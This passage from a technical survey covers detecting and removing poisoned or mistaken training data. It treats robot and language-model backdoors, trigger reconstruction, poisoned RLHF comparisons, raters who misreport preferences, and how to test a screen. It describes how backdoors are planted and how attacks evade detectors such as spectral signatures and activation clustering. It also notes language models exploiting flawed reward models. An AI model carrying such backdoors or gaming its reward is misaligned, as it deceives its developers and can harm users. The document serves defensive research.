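The average squared distance from the mean is 0.8 for the first number and 4.8 for the second. The direction of greatest variation is therefore v = (0, 1), and the two planted frames get by far the highest scores.

The method relies on the planted examples causing more variation than anything else. Suppose the first number is 5 or −5 in the clean frames, perhaps because half of them show left-hand bends and half show right-hand bends. Its average squared distance from the mean is then 20, so v becomes (1, 0). Every clean frame now scores 25 and the planted ones score 0, so the engineer would discard only good data.

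The same problem arises when planted frames are rare. If the first number is 2 or −2 in the clean frames, the method still works when 20% of frames are planted, but fails when only 1% are. Attacks often remain effective at 1%. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code, reports that every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned.

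Human demonstrations are likely to be difficult for this method because people take the same action in many different situations. If the actions are continuous, the engineer also has to divide them into groups that can serve as labels before using the method.

Tran and colleagues reported that the method cleaned poisoned image datasets effectively. Simpler measures did worse; for example, the overall size of the representation overlapped substantially between clean and backdoored images. But the poisoned images they tested had a visible trigger and the wrong label.

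*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. The defender was told which class contained the poison, which a real defender wouldn't know. The method flagged 135 images in a class that contained 100 poisoned ones. For most class pairs tested, it found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found about half. The method relies on poisoned and clean images having different representations, but here the representations were very similar.

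That result may not apply to the racing attack. The patch is visible in the altered frames, and the policy clearly learned to respond to it, so the policy's representations of those frames may well be distinct from those of clean frames.

### Activation clustering

Activation clustering uses the same representations but looks for groups instead of a single direction. The defender reduces each representation to a few numbers, divides the examples with a given label into two clusters, and inspects both clusters. If some examples are planted, they should form a small, tight cluster, because the network uses the trigger to choose their label and ordinary features to choose the label for the rest.

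Grouping suspicious examples, rather than only scoring them individually, lets a reviewer see what they have in common. A patch that is easy to overlook in one frame may be obvious when it appears in the same corner of forty frames.

However, good demonstrations also form groups. In the example with left-hand and right-hand bends, dividing the ten frames into two clusters would separate left from right and put the planted frames in one of those clusters. A small cluster might also consist of recoveries, or of recordings by one operator with an unusual method. A defender who deletes the smaller cluster without looking at it may discard the most useful data.

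*Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization* (2021) considers an attacker who knows about these methods. It tests attacks against activation clustering, spectral signatures, and a third method that learns from a small trusted set what clean representations look like. All three assume that clean and planted examples have different representations, so the attack trains the network to make those representations more alike.

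To do this, the attacker must control training. All three methods are therefore more trustworthy for a defender who trains on a suspect dataset than for one who has downloaded a finished model. But the hidden-trigger result shows that an attacker who controls only the data can sometimes defeat spectral signatures.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender with a finished model and some clean inputs can try to find the trigger. The best-known method, Neural Cleanse, searches each possible label for the smallest change to the inputs that makes the model output that label almost every time. Without a backdoor, the change should have to be large. If one label needs only a tiny change, the defender has probably found a trigger, or something that works like one.

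For the racing policy, hypothetical results might look like this:

| Action | Pixels that must change |
|---|---|
| Accelerate | 9 |
| Brake | 380 |
| Turn left | 400 |
| Turn right | 450 |
| Do nothing | 500 |

The usual test for an abnormal result uses the median, here 400. The distances from it are 391, 20, 0, 50 and 100, and their median is 50. Multiplying that by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 74. "Accelerate" is 391 / 74, or about 5.3, of these units below the median, well past the usual limit of 2. The defender can then search the training data for the reconstructed patch to find the planted frames.

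The method assumes a short list of possible outputs and a small, fixed trigger in the kind of input being searched. Often neither assumption holds for robot models. Their actions are continuous and unfold over many steps, so the defender has to guess which behaviours an attacker might want. The trigger can also be an ordinary object whose appearance changes with the viewing angle.

In the attack by Guo and colleagues, the trigger is the arm's starting position, so searching the camera images would not find it. Searching the arm's positions might be easier than searching images, because six joint angles describe a position while an image has thousands of pixels. A defender could shift the recorded angles slightly and look for positions where the policy's actions change abruptly. Some abrupt changes would be legitimate, so a person would have to check them.

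An attacker who expects defenders to search only one type of input can make the trigger depend on several types. Li and colleagues' attack activates only when a certain object is in view and the instruction contains a certain word. Searching only the images, with normal instructions, would be unlikely to reveal it.

### Testing and cleaning the trained policy

The most direct test is to show the policy possible triggers and watch how it responds. The right trigger is hard to guess, and even a correct guess can give a reassuring result. When Kalra and colleagues showed their poisoned racing policy the trigger patch at 100 random moments, the average reward fell by only about 5%, from 833 to 795. When they chose moments at which the policy was confident that some other action was right, it fell to about −4,700. The timing matters because accelerating into a sharp bend can end the race, while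 accelerating on a straight does little harm. A defender should therefore test candidate triggers at moments when only one action is safe, and check individual actions as well as the total reward.

Defenders can also monitor a deployed policy for unusual behaviour. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) found that an isolation forest applied to predicted actions flagged 96–98% of triggered inputs for an earlier attack but only 1–18% for two newer ones. Two other tests did detect the newer attacks on the main datasets.

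Instead of looking for a backdoor, engineers can try to remove whatever might be there. Huang and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on their own attack:

| Treatment | Attacker's task completed, with trigger | Instructed task completed, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 steps of further training on clean data | 77.4% | 94.6% |
| 5,000 steps of further training on clean data | 73.4% | 90.2% |
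| Compressing the camera images | 75.2% | 92.4% |
| Blurring the camera images | 72.6% | 91.0% |

The attack kept at least 84% of its original success after the treatments. Part of the drop may have come from the robot getting worse overall, since it also completed fewer of its instructed tasks.

Souly and colleagues had somewhat better results from further training on clean data. It slowly weakened a backdoor that made a language model switch from English to German, but the speed depended on how they had mixed the planted examples into the original training data. A defender would not know how the examples were mixed in, so could not tell how long to continue.

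Guo and colleagues tried pruning, which removes some of the network's neurons in the hope of removing the backdoor too. Their attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, and ordinary performance worsened as they pruned more. Compressing the camera images to 50% quality lowered the attack's success rate only to 86%. Semantic Shield, a defence designed for models that combine images and text, lowered it from 90.0% to 89.7%.

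Image compression and Semantic Shield could hardly have worked here, because both process camera images and the trigger is the arm's position. The results are good evidence that defences borrowed from image models can miss triggers in a robot's other inputs, but weak evidence that this backdoor is hard to stop. Having the controller move the arm to a fixed position before each task should block it, as long as the attacker can't change that position. Guo and colleagues imagine the attacker as a maintenance technician, who might be able to change it.

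Other approaches limit the damage without finding the planted examples. One is to train policies on separate parts of the data and have them vote. Researchers have also proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test of the model.

### Defences made for robots

Guo and colleagues wrote that no defences existed for vision-language-action models, so they borrowed theirs. At least two 2026 papers have since proposed defences for these models. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) reconstructs parts of the visual input to erase a trigger. Syeda and Elmahallawy point out that defences of this kind do not cover an attack whose trigger is the arm's position and a word in the instruction.

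*TMT* (2026) proposes a detector that runs while the robot works and is meant to handle tasks it has not seen before. In one real-robot example of what the detector has to catch, the robot was told to put a carrot in a pot. It did so without the trigger, but when the trigger, an eggplant, was on the table, it picked up a knife instead and moved it to the middle of the workspace.

*TMT* also includes preliminary results for removing backdoors. After this treatment, models poisoned by three different attacks completed 91.8% to 94.6% of their ordinary simulated tasks, so their normal skills were largely intact. These figures don't establish that the backdoors were removed, because that would require the success rates with the trigger present.

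Both defences act on the trained policy and leave the planted demonstrations in the dataset, where they can poison the next model trained on it. The evidence above comes from images, text and robots, so it is unclear how well it applies to agents that operate computers. Records of computer use are in some ways easier to screen, because clicks and keystrokes form natural groups. But a trigger could be any wording on any web page the agent visits, and Souly and colleagues list backdoors in agents as a subject for future work.

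A detector that catches a trigger in use could still help to clean the data, because it would give the engineer failed rollouts to trace. By comparing those rollouts with successful ones, CUPID or a similar method might rank the planted demonstrations among the most harmful. This is a reasonable expectation but not a demonstrated result, since the experiments described earlier tested these methods on ordinary failures. If it works, the engineer could use the collection records to find out who supplied those demonstrations and what else came from the same source.

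## Screening human comparisons and ratings

A language model usually goes through a further stage of training in which people compare its answers instead of writing their own. A rater picks the better of two answers to a prompt. Engineers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which of two outputs people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Robot developers can use it too, by having raters compare short clips of behaviour.

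### How a comparison becomes a standard

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each answer a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters will pick A 73% of the time. The loss is the negative natural log of the predicted probability of the rater's choice, which is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training lowers the average loss, so the gap between two scores comes to reflect how reliably people choose one answer over the other.

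A wrong demonstration shows one wrong answer to one prompt, whereas a wrong comparison alters how the reward model scores many answers that no rater has seen. If raters pick a confident false answer over a hesitant true one, the reward model may learn to score confidence highly, and the language model can then earn a higher score by sounding confident about everything. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes this sequence, in which the reward model memorises mistaken patterns and the language model exploits them.

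Optimisation also amplifies the majority's preference. Engineers normally subtract a penalty from the score, with strength β, for straying from the original model. The best policy with this penalty multiplies the original odds of writing A rather than B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where r_A and r_B are the scores of A and B. Suppose the original model writes A and B equally often, and raters prefer A 60% of the time. The score gap is then log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. With β at 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the model writes A 98% of the time. A policy that cloned demonstrations with the same split would write A about 60% of the time. The amplification helps when the majority is right, because it suppresses the minority's errors, but if A contains a flaw that most raters overlook, that flaw goes from common to nearly universal in the model's output.

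### Slips, tastes and strategies

A rater who picks B when most people pick A may have made a mistake, may prefer B, or may be trying to steer the model. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases, but whoever collects the data would want to correct the mistake, keep or at least study the difference in preference, and exclude the manipulation.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from mistakes and as signal when it comes from people's beliefs and experience. Whether a sincere minority choice counts as an error depends on the role the developer hired raters to fill, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three such roles. Raters may extend the developer's own judgement, in which case a choice that contradicts the guidelines is wrong even if it is sincere. They may supply evidence about some fact,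 in which case they can be mistaken about it. Or they may have authority as representatives of the public, in which case a sincere choice can hardly be an error.

Asking someone to judge the same item again can expose guessing, and it also helps separate mistakes from differences in taste. The vote count alone is not enough to tell them apart. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that the persistent part of a disagreement shows up in the difference between how often two people disagree on an item and how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer.

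| | Everyone prefers A but slips 20% of the time | 80% always pick A, 20% always pick B |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for A | 80% | 80% |
| Two raters disagree | 32% | 32% |
| One rater disagrees with themselves | 32% | 0% |
| Difference | 0 points | 32 points |

The method works only if raters don't remember their first answer, and it can't expose someone who lies consistently.

Some people answer even when they have no real preference, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). In its experiments, filtering out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, though the new verdicts were not necessarily more accurate. This filter would probably also favour manipulators, who have a reason to be more consistent than an honest person who finds the choice difficult.

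Records of what raters read can also help identify mistaken ratings. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record which parts of the prompt and answers raters read. A mistake is more plausible when a rater skipped one answer than when they reread both. But in that dataset, raters who read less of an answer did not disagree with others more often, so skipping is weak evidence by itself.

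Numerical ratings add a further difficulty because people use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. A screen for unusual scoring would flag people for their scoring style. Comparisons largely avoid this problem and also produced somewhat better agreement in the study. Each rater's ranking correlated with the consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons, against 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

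Most of these checks need several people's labels on each item and a record of who gave them. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that few public datasets have both. PRISM has only one participant per conversation, and HelpSteer2 includes only combined scores. MultiPref is an exception, with two crowdworkers and two experts judging each of its 10,461 comparisons.

Ratings from ordinary chatbot users are even harder to check, since nobody can give anonymous volunteers a qualification test. *Users as Annotators* (2025) filters and weights these users' choices using a known performance gap between models. The idea is presumably that a user who often prefers the weaker model's answers is not reading carefully, though some may just have unusual tastes.

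### Reward models as detectors

A reward model can help find bad comparisons, much as confident learning finds bad labels. The engineer subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score. If the result is negative, the model scored the rejected answer higher than the one the rater chose.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. The comparisons came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs.

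To test whether low gaps indicated mistakes, they had GPT-4 label held-out comparisons. Its labels matched the human choice on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps, 54.4% of pairs with a gap near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps. They also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. The models trained on the two tenths with the lowest gaps did worse than guessing, and flipping the labels in those tenths improved them.

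This is good evidence that an ensemble can find comparisons that conflict with the rest of the data, but weaker evidence that the raters were wrong. Wang and colleagues cite about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers. If every disagreement came from a random mistake, and both groups made mistakes equally often, each would be wrong about 25% of the time, which matches the share of negative gaps. But if the disagreements were all differences of taste, neither group would be wrong.

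The ten models also share biases, because they are trained on the same data in different orders. If raters consistently prefer longer answers, all ten models will learn to score longer answers higher, and the few comparisons where a rater correctly chose a short answer will get negative gaps. Using reward models trained on other data would reduce this problem, but would introduce other biases.

### What a benchmark of cleaning methods found

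In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning comparisons on four public datasets, including both human and machine labels. They trained the language model Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model itself, so training needs no separate reward model. They then scored the trained model's answers with a reward model that had not been used for cleaning. The table gives average scores for some of the methods.

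| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o finds suspects, remove them | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Lowest reward gaps, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Lowest reward gaps, flip the label | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority of six public reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
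| Majority of six public reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep only the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs whose labels most of the six reward models contradicted gave the highest score on every dataset. Ranking pairs by reward gap, Wang and colleagues' method, helped much less. Flipping the labels usually did worse than removing the pairs. Yeh and Li found a likely reason when they read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2. Many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be bad, so neither label is right.

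The last row of the table also suggests that some of the benefit of cleaning may come from discarding poor prompts rather than catching rating errors. Keeping complex prompts clearly raised the score on two datasets, even though this method doesn't check the labels.

*RLTHF* (2025) had better results with flipping. It flipped the labels that a reward model disagreed with (25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a set of summaries), and models trained on the new labels improved more than models trained on the original ones. The comparison did not include removal, but the result still conflicts with Yeh and Li's finding that flipping by reward gap lowered the score on the Anthropic data. The studies evaluated their models differently, and I don't think the evidence settles which result is right.

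Yeh and Li recommend removing 20% to 30% of the data, but their results are mixed. On UltraFeedback, removing any share from 10% to 40% by reward gap lowered the average score, and larger shares lowered it more. They also measured how often GPT-4o judged answers from the model trained on cleaned data to be at least as good as those from the model trained on uncleaned data. This measure is easy to misread because it counts ties as successes. Cleaning UltraFeedback by reward gap scored 68% on it even though the average score fell.

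Nobody knows which comparisons in these datasets are wrong, so the benchmark can't measure any method's precision or recall. The best cleaning used reward models, and so did the scoring. The gain may partly reflect training data that match reward models' preferences more closely and represent raters who disagreed with them less. Yeh and Li found that people agreed well with GPT-4o's judgments on a sample of 50, which makes this possibility less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

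### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

An engineer who knows how often raters err can correct for it without finding the individual errors. Suppose each label is wrong with probability ε, regardless of what the pair contains. Write ℓ for the ordinary loss. The aim is a corrected loss, c, whose average over the random errors equals the ordinary loss on the true label. That gives two equations:

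(1 − ε) × c(true label) + ε × c(opposite label) = ℓ(true label)

(1 − ε) × c(opposite label) + ε × c(true label) = ℓ(opposite label)

Multiply the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtract. The terms in c(opposite label) cancel, and since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, what remains is

c(true label) = [(1 − ε) × ℓ(true label) − ε × ℓ(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

The formula is symmetric, so it applies to whichever label the rater gave. At ε = 0.2, the given label has a weight of 1.33 and the opposite label has a weight of −0.33. In the earlier example, with scores of 2 and 1 and A truly better, the corrected loss is −0.02 when the rater picks A and 1.65 when the rater picks B by mistake. Averaged over 80% correct choices and 20% mistakes, the corrected loss is 0.31, which equals the loss with no errors.

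The correction requires many more comparisons as ε approaches 0.5. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that reaching a given level of performance takes about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as it would with clean labels.

| Error rate ε | Weight on the given label | Weight on the opposite label | Comparisons needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.6 times |
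| 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2.8 times |
| 0.4 | 3 | −2 | 25 times |
| 0.49 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 2,500 times |

At 0.5, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on a task of writing positive film reviews, flipping each label with probability 0.4. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and the corrected version 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. The conditions were favourable because the researchers set the error rate themselves and kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality. With real comparisons they had to guess ε, and of the four values they tried, 0.1 worked best on the Anthropic data. The corrected loss also beat ordinary DPO on that data, but in Yeh and Li's benchmark it scored lower than ordinary DPO on all four uncleaned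 datasets, including 4.24 against 6.00 on Anthropic-HH.

*CleanRM* (2026) points out that error rates generally can't be determined from noisy labels alone, and uses a few clean labels for calibration. If careful rechecking of 200 random comparisons finds 40 errors, the error rate ε is about 0.2, give or take 0.06.

Random errors are also the least harmful kind. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), giving half of the training examples arbitrary labels lowered a reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench test only from 84.3% to 75.7%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the trend its theory predicted still held when 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differed from the noiseless ones, though the theory requires more comparisons in that case. Flipping random pairs is the standard way to test robustness, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian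 Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), so a method can pass without being tested against raters who mislabel deliberately.

A hostile rater violates the assumption behind the correction by choosing which labels to flip. Suppose 200 of 10,000 comparisons concern one topic, and a rater reverses all 200 while everybody else is accurate. The overall error rate is 2%, so the formula gives the false labels a weight of 1.02 and the true ones −0.02. The reward model learns reversed preferences on that topic, slightly more strongly than it would without the correction. Using the topic's own error rate of 100% would reverse the labels correctly, but the engineer would have to know which topic to check.

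Honest raters also violate the assumption, though to a lesser degree, because their errors cluster on difficult pairs, just as demonstrators' errors cluster on difficult grasps. Raters may also give too much weight to the end of a robot clip. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) simulates raters with five kinds of error, including this bias.

### Poisoned comparisons

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a rater who uses comparisons to plant a backdoor that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed about the same even with 10% poisoned. The 0.5% amounted to 212 comparisons, which would take about seven hours at two minutes each.

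Getting the backdoor into the finished chatbot required poisoning more of the comparisons, around 5% for models of up to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned reward model only scores text that the language model writes during the second stage of training, and a rater can't control that text. Rando and Tramèr therefore described RLHF as surprisingly robust.

Later work casts some doubt on that conclusion. *SAFER* (2025) summarises studies in which poisoning 0.5% of comparisons was enough to plant a harmful backdoor through DPO, which uses no separate reward model, and in which flipping 0.3% of labels was enough to manipulate a model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that in PoisonBench, a benchmark of such attacks, some backdoors also responded to variants of the trigger absent from training. A defender searching for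 one exact phrase could miss these variants.

A model that learns a planted preference may not act on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two models with DPO on data that were 10% poisoned. The rate at which they favoured the attacker's answer rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for one model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for the other, but the preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. A defender who samples a model's answers may therefore underestimate how strongly it has learned the planted preference.

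*SAFER* notes that most studies demonstrate attacks, not ways to detect them. An ensemble trained on the poisoned data would probably learn the planted preference and give those pairs a positive gap. Outside reward models that never trained on the trigger seem more promising, because they would probably vote against any pair in which the rater chose the harmful answer. Yeh and Li's benchmark did not include planted pairs, so this is a guess. Rando and Tramèr also suggest having different people write the prompts and judge the answers, since the same person did both in the Anthropic data.

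Some developers now avoid human comparisons for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) observes that this training uses no outside preference labels, so a hostile rater has no labels to corrupt. Developers still need people to judge tone, tact and harmlessness.

### Raters who misreport to get their way

A rater may also lie to pull the model towards their own taste, without wanting to damage it. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

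One of their examples, with labels added here, has two raters and two styles of answer. Style A has half a unit of detail and half a unit of caution, and style B has three quarters of a unit of detail and no caution. Rater 1 cares only about detail, and rater 2 only about caution.

| | Style A | Style B | Style chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's true value | 0.5 | 0.75 | |
| Rater 2's true value | 0.5 | 0 | |
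| Total, both honest | 1 | 0.75 | A |
| Rater 1's value, pretending to dislike caution | 0 | 0.75 | |
| Total, with rater 1 pretending | 0.5 | 0.75 | B |

Rater 1 gains 0.25 by pretending to dislike something they don't care about, and rater 2 loses everything. In the worst case, one such rater among many can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

A strategyproof method, under which no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, can greatly reduce raters' total satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any such method can be limited to 1/k of the best achievable total, or 10% with ten raters. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between two fixed options, and either can serve everybody else very badly.

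They then propose a compromise based on medians. The method uses each rater's comparisons to estimate how much that person values each feature of an answer, then takes the median for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose five raters value caution at 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1. The mean is 0.48 and the median is 0.3. If the first rater pretends to value it at −5, the mean falls to −0.52, but the median stays at 0.3. When everyone is honest, however, the median gives the raters less total satisfaction than the mean, which maximises it.

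Under this method, the most a rater can gain by lying roughly halves each time the number of comparisons they judge quadruples. The loss from using medians shrinks as the number of raters grows. But errors in estimating each person's values can count up to k times as much in the performance guarantee, even if all the raters want the same thing. The guarantees also assume that a model can adjust each feature independently, even though adding detail usually makes an answer longer.

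*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests voting rules that are harder to manipulate than the averaging implicit in ordinary RLHF. RLHF is vulnerable partly because the Bradley–Terry formula infers how strongly a rater prefers an answer from how often they pick it. Someone who mildly prefers A should sometimes pick B, so they can make their preference look overwhelming by picking A every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if raters could misreport only which answer they prefer, and not how strongly, RLHF would approach a strategyproof rule.

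The median method needs many comparisons from each rater and a reliable record of who made them, which most public datasets lack. It also weights every account equally, so someone who controls three of five accounts can set the median to any value.

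## Testing the screen and deciding what to do with what it flags

A screen produces a list of suspect demonstrations or ratings. Before acting on it, an engineer needs to know how many of the suspects are actually bad, how many bad examples the screen missed, and whether removing the suspects improves the trained system. Real datasets don't contain these answers, so the usual test is to plant defects and count how many the screen finds.

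### Planting known defects

A test that covers all three questions might run as follows:

1. Take demonstrations that somebody has checked closely and divide them into two batches, one for adjusting the screen and one for testing it.
2. Have a colleague plant defects of each kind in both batches, such as tremor, early release, wrong instructions and trigger patches. The colleague also adds good demonstrations that look odd, such as recoveries and unusual routes, and keeps the list of what went where.
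3. Run the screen on the test batch without seeing that list, at the cut-off intended for the real data.
4. Calculate precision, then recall for each kind of defect, and count how many ordinary and odd good demonstrations the screen flagged.
5. Train one policy on everything, one on what the screen kept, one on a random subset of the same size, and one on the known good demonstrations.
6. Repeat step 5 with several random seeds, drawing a new random subset each time, and compare the success rates.

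Adjusting a cut-off until it catches the planted defects shows only that it catches those defects, so the test needs a separate batch. Recall has to be measured separately for each kind of defect because an average can hide a complete failure on one kind, as it would with Bedi's isolation forest.

Planted defects can also be too easy to find. An edited file may contain traces that a real mistake would not leave, such as a gripper command that doesn't match the movement that follows. It is safer to have an operator physically perform some of the errors, and to make the bad recordings about as long as the good ones.

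Sojib and colleagues ran a small test on a task with more than one correct approach. In a simulated kitchen, 20 demonstrations picked up a pot by its left handle, 20 by its right handle, and 20 contained errors. BED and DemInf both found all the bad demonstrations. But neither handle was rare, so the test did not show what happens to demonstrations of a good approach that only one or two people use.

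The number of planted defects limits how precisely a test can measure recall. If a screen catches 18 of 20, its measured recall is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 70% to 97%. If it catches 90 of 100, the interval narrows to about 83% to 94%.

Comparing the screened set with the full set shows whether filtering is worthwhile. Removing data changes training even when the choice is arbitrary, so a comparison with a random subset is needed to tell whether the result depended on which demonstrations the screen removed. Kulkarni and colleagues made both comparisons in their block-pushing test, but on robomimic they compared their selections only with the full set. Sojib and colleagues list no random subset among the baselines in their test of spectral power.

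### How many trials and seeds

Success rates from a few rollouts are very noisy. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands. Among the papers that stated how many real-world trials they ran for each success rate, the most common number was 10. Even with 20 trials per policy, a 20-point difference, such as 16 successes against 12, could easily be chance.

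Abuelsamen calculates that estimating one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 trials. Comparing two policies takes fewer trials if both start from the same positions. In that case, 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference, assuming the policies get different outcomes in about 30% of pairs.

The person running the trials can also bias the result. In the TRI LBM Team's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), evaluators ran the policies in random order without knowing which was which. The team used 50 rollouts per task, policy and condition on real robots and 200 in simulation. When other people rechecked about 27% of the real rollouts, they still found a 2.3% discrepancy in the success results.

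Running ten more trials because the first ten look promising makes a false positive more likely. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) offers a test that accounts for this, so an engineer can check the results as they come in and stop once they are clear. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this kind of test to scores for partial progress. According to Abuelsamen, graded scores can establish a difference in 18 trials that would take 80 trials scored only as success or failure.

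More rollouts give a better estimate of one trained policy's success rate, but they don't show what another training run would have produced. Bedi (2026), in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, trained five policies on one task after the same kind of filtering, changing only the seed. Their success rates were 90%, 3%, 0%, 97% and 100%. The average was 31% after three seeds and 58% after five. With results this variable, reliably detecting a 20-point difference would take about 80 seeds per condition. An engineer should measure the spread in a pilot before deciding how many seeds to run.

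### The arithmetic of rare errors

Planted tests usually contain far more errors than real data, so their precision figures don't carry over. If b is the contamination rate, r the recall and f the share of good demonstrations that the screen wrongly flags, then

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The table applies a screen with 90% recall to three hypothetical datasets. In each, it wrongly flags 5% of the good examples.

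| Dataset | Bad | Bad and flagged | Good but flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted test, 1,000 demonstrations | 400 | 360 | 30 | 92% |
| 10,000 demonstrations, 2% bad | 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 1 million examples, 250 bad | 250 | 225 | 49,988 | 0.45% |

The screen is equally good in all three rows and would have the same AUROC in each, so a high AUROC doesn't rule out most of the flags being wrong.

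Low precision matters most when people have to review the flags. At a minute each, the 670 flags in the middle row take about 11 hours to review, and the 50,213 in the last row take about 837 hours. A reviewer who sees about 220 good examples for every bad one will probably also start to miss the bad ones.

Deleting everything flagged can make sense even at low precision. In the set of 10,000, it cuts the contamination rate from 2% to 0.2% but loses 5% of the good demonstrations. In the set of a million, it leaves 25 bad examples. Souly and colleagues' backdoor worked with 250 planted documents but not with 100, so removing all but 25 might prevent a similar attack. But an attacker who knew the recall could plant 2,500 so that about 250 remain, and one who knew how the screen works could design examples it seldom catches.

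A second screen helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it has the same error rates and the engineer acts only on examples that both screens flag, precision rises from 27% to 87% in the set of 10,000, while recall falls to 81%. In the set of a million, precision reaches only 7.5%. The second screen would help much less if both penalised unusual movement, because they would tend to flag the same good demonstrations.

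Checking the flagged demonstrations doesn't reveal missed errors, so somebody also has to review a random sample of the demonstrations that passed. Suppose a reviewer watches 300 of the 9,330 unflagged demonstrations and finds nothing wrong. That result is consistent with as many as 1% of the 9,330 being bad, or about 93 missed errors, in which case recall would be only 66%.

### Does better detection give a better policy?

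Bedi tested this directly in two preprints from June 2026. The better controlled experiment used a simulated pick-and-place task in which 40% of the demonstrations had defects. Every policy was trained on 150 demonstrations, so the contaminated set also served as a random subset of the same size.

| Score used to filter | AUROC, perturbations | Success, perturbations | AUROC, early release | Success, early release |
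|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (contaminated set) | – | 55.3% | – | 36.0% |
| Isolation forest | 0.968 | 71.3% | 0.543 | 35.3% |
| Smoothness | 0.478 | 70.0% | 0.244 | 27.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.871 | – | 0.863 | 48.0% |
| Agreement with the average path | 0.528 | – | 0.762 | 37.3% |
| Perfect (clean demonstrations only) | – | 72.0% | – | 62.7% |

For perturbations, filtering with the isolation forest closed nearly the whole gap. Filtering by smoothness did almost as well, even though smoothness was slightly worse than guessing at finding the defects. Success with these two scores varied by 9 to 11 points across only three seeds, so Bedi calls the sizes of these improvements suggestive.

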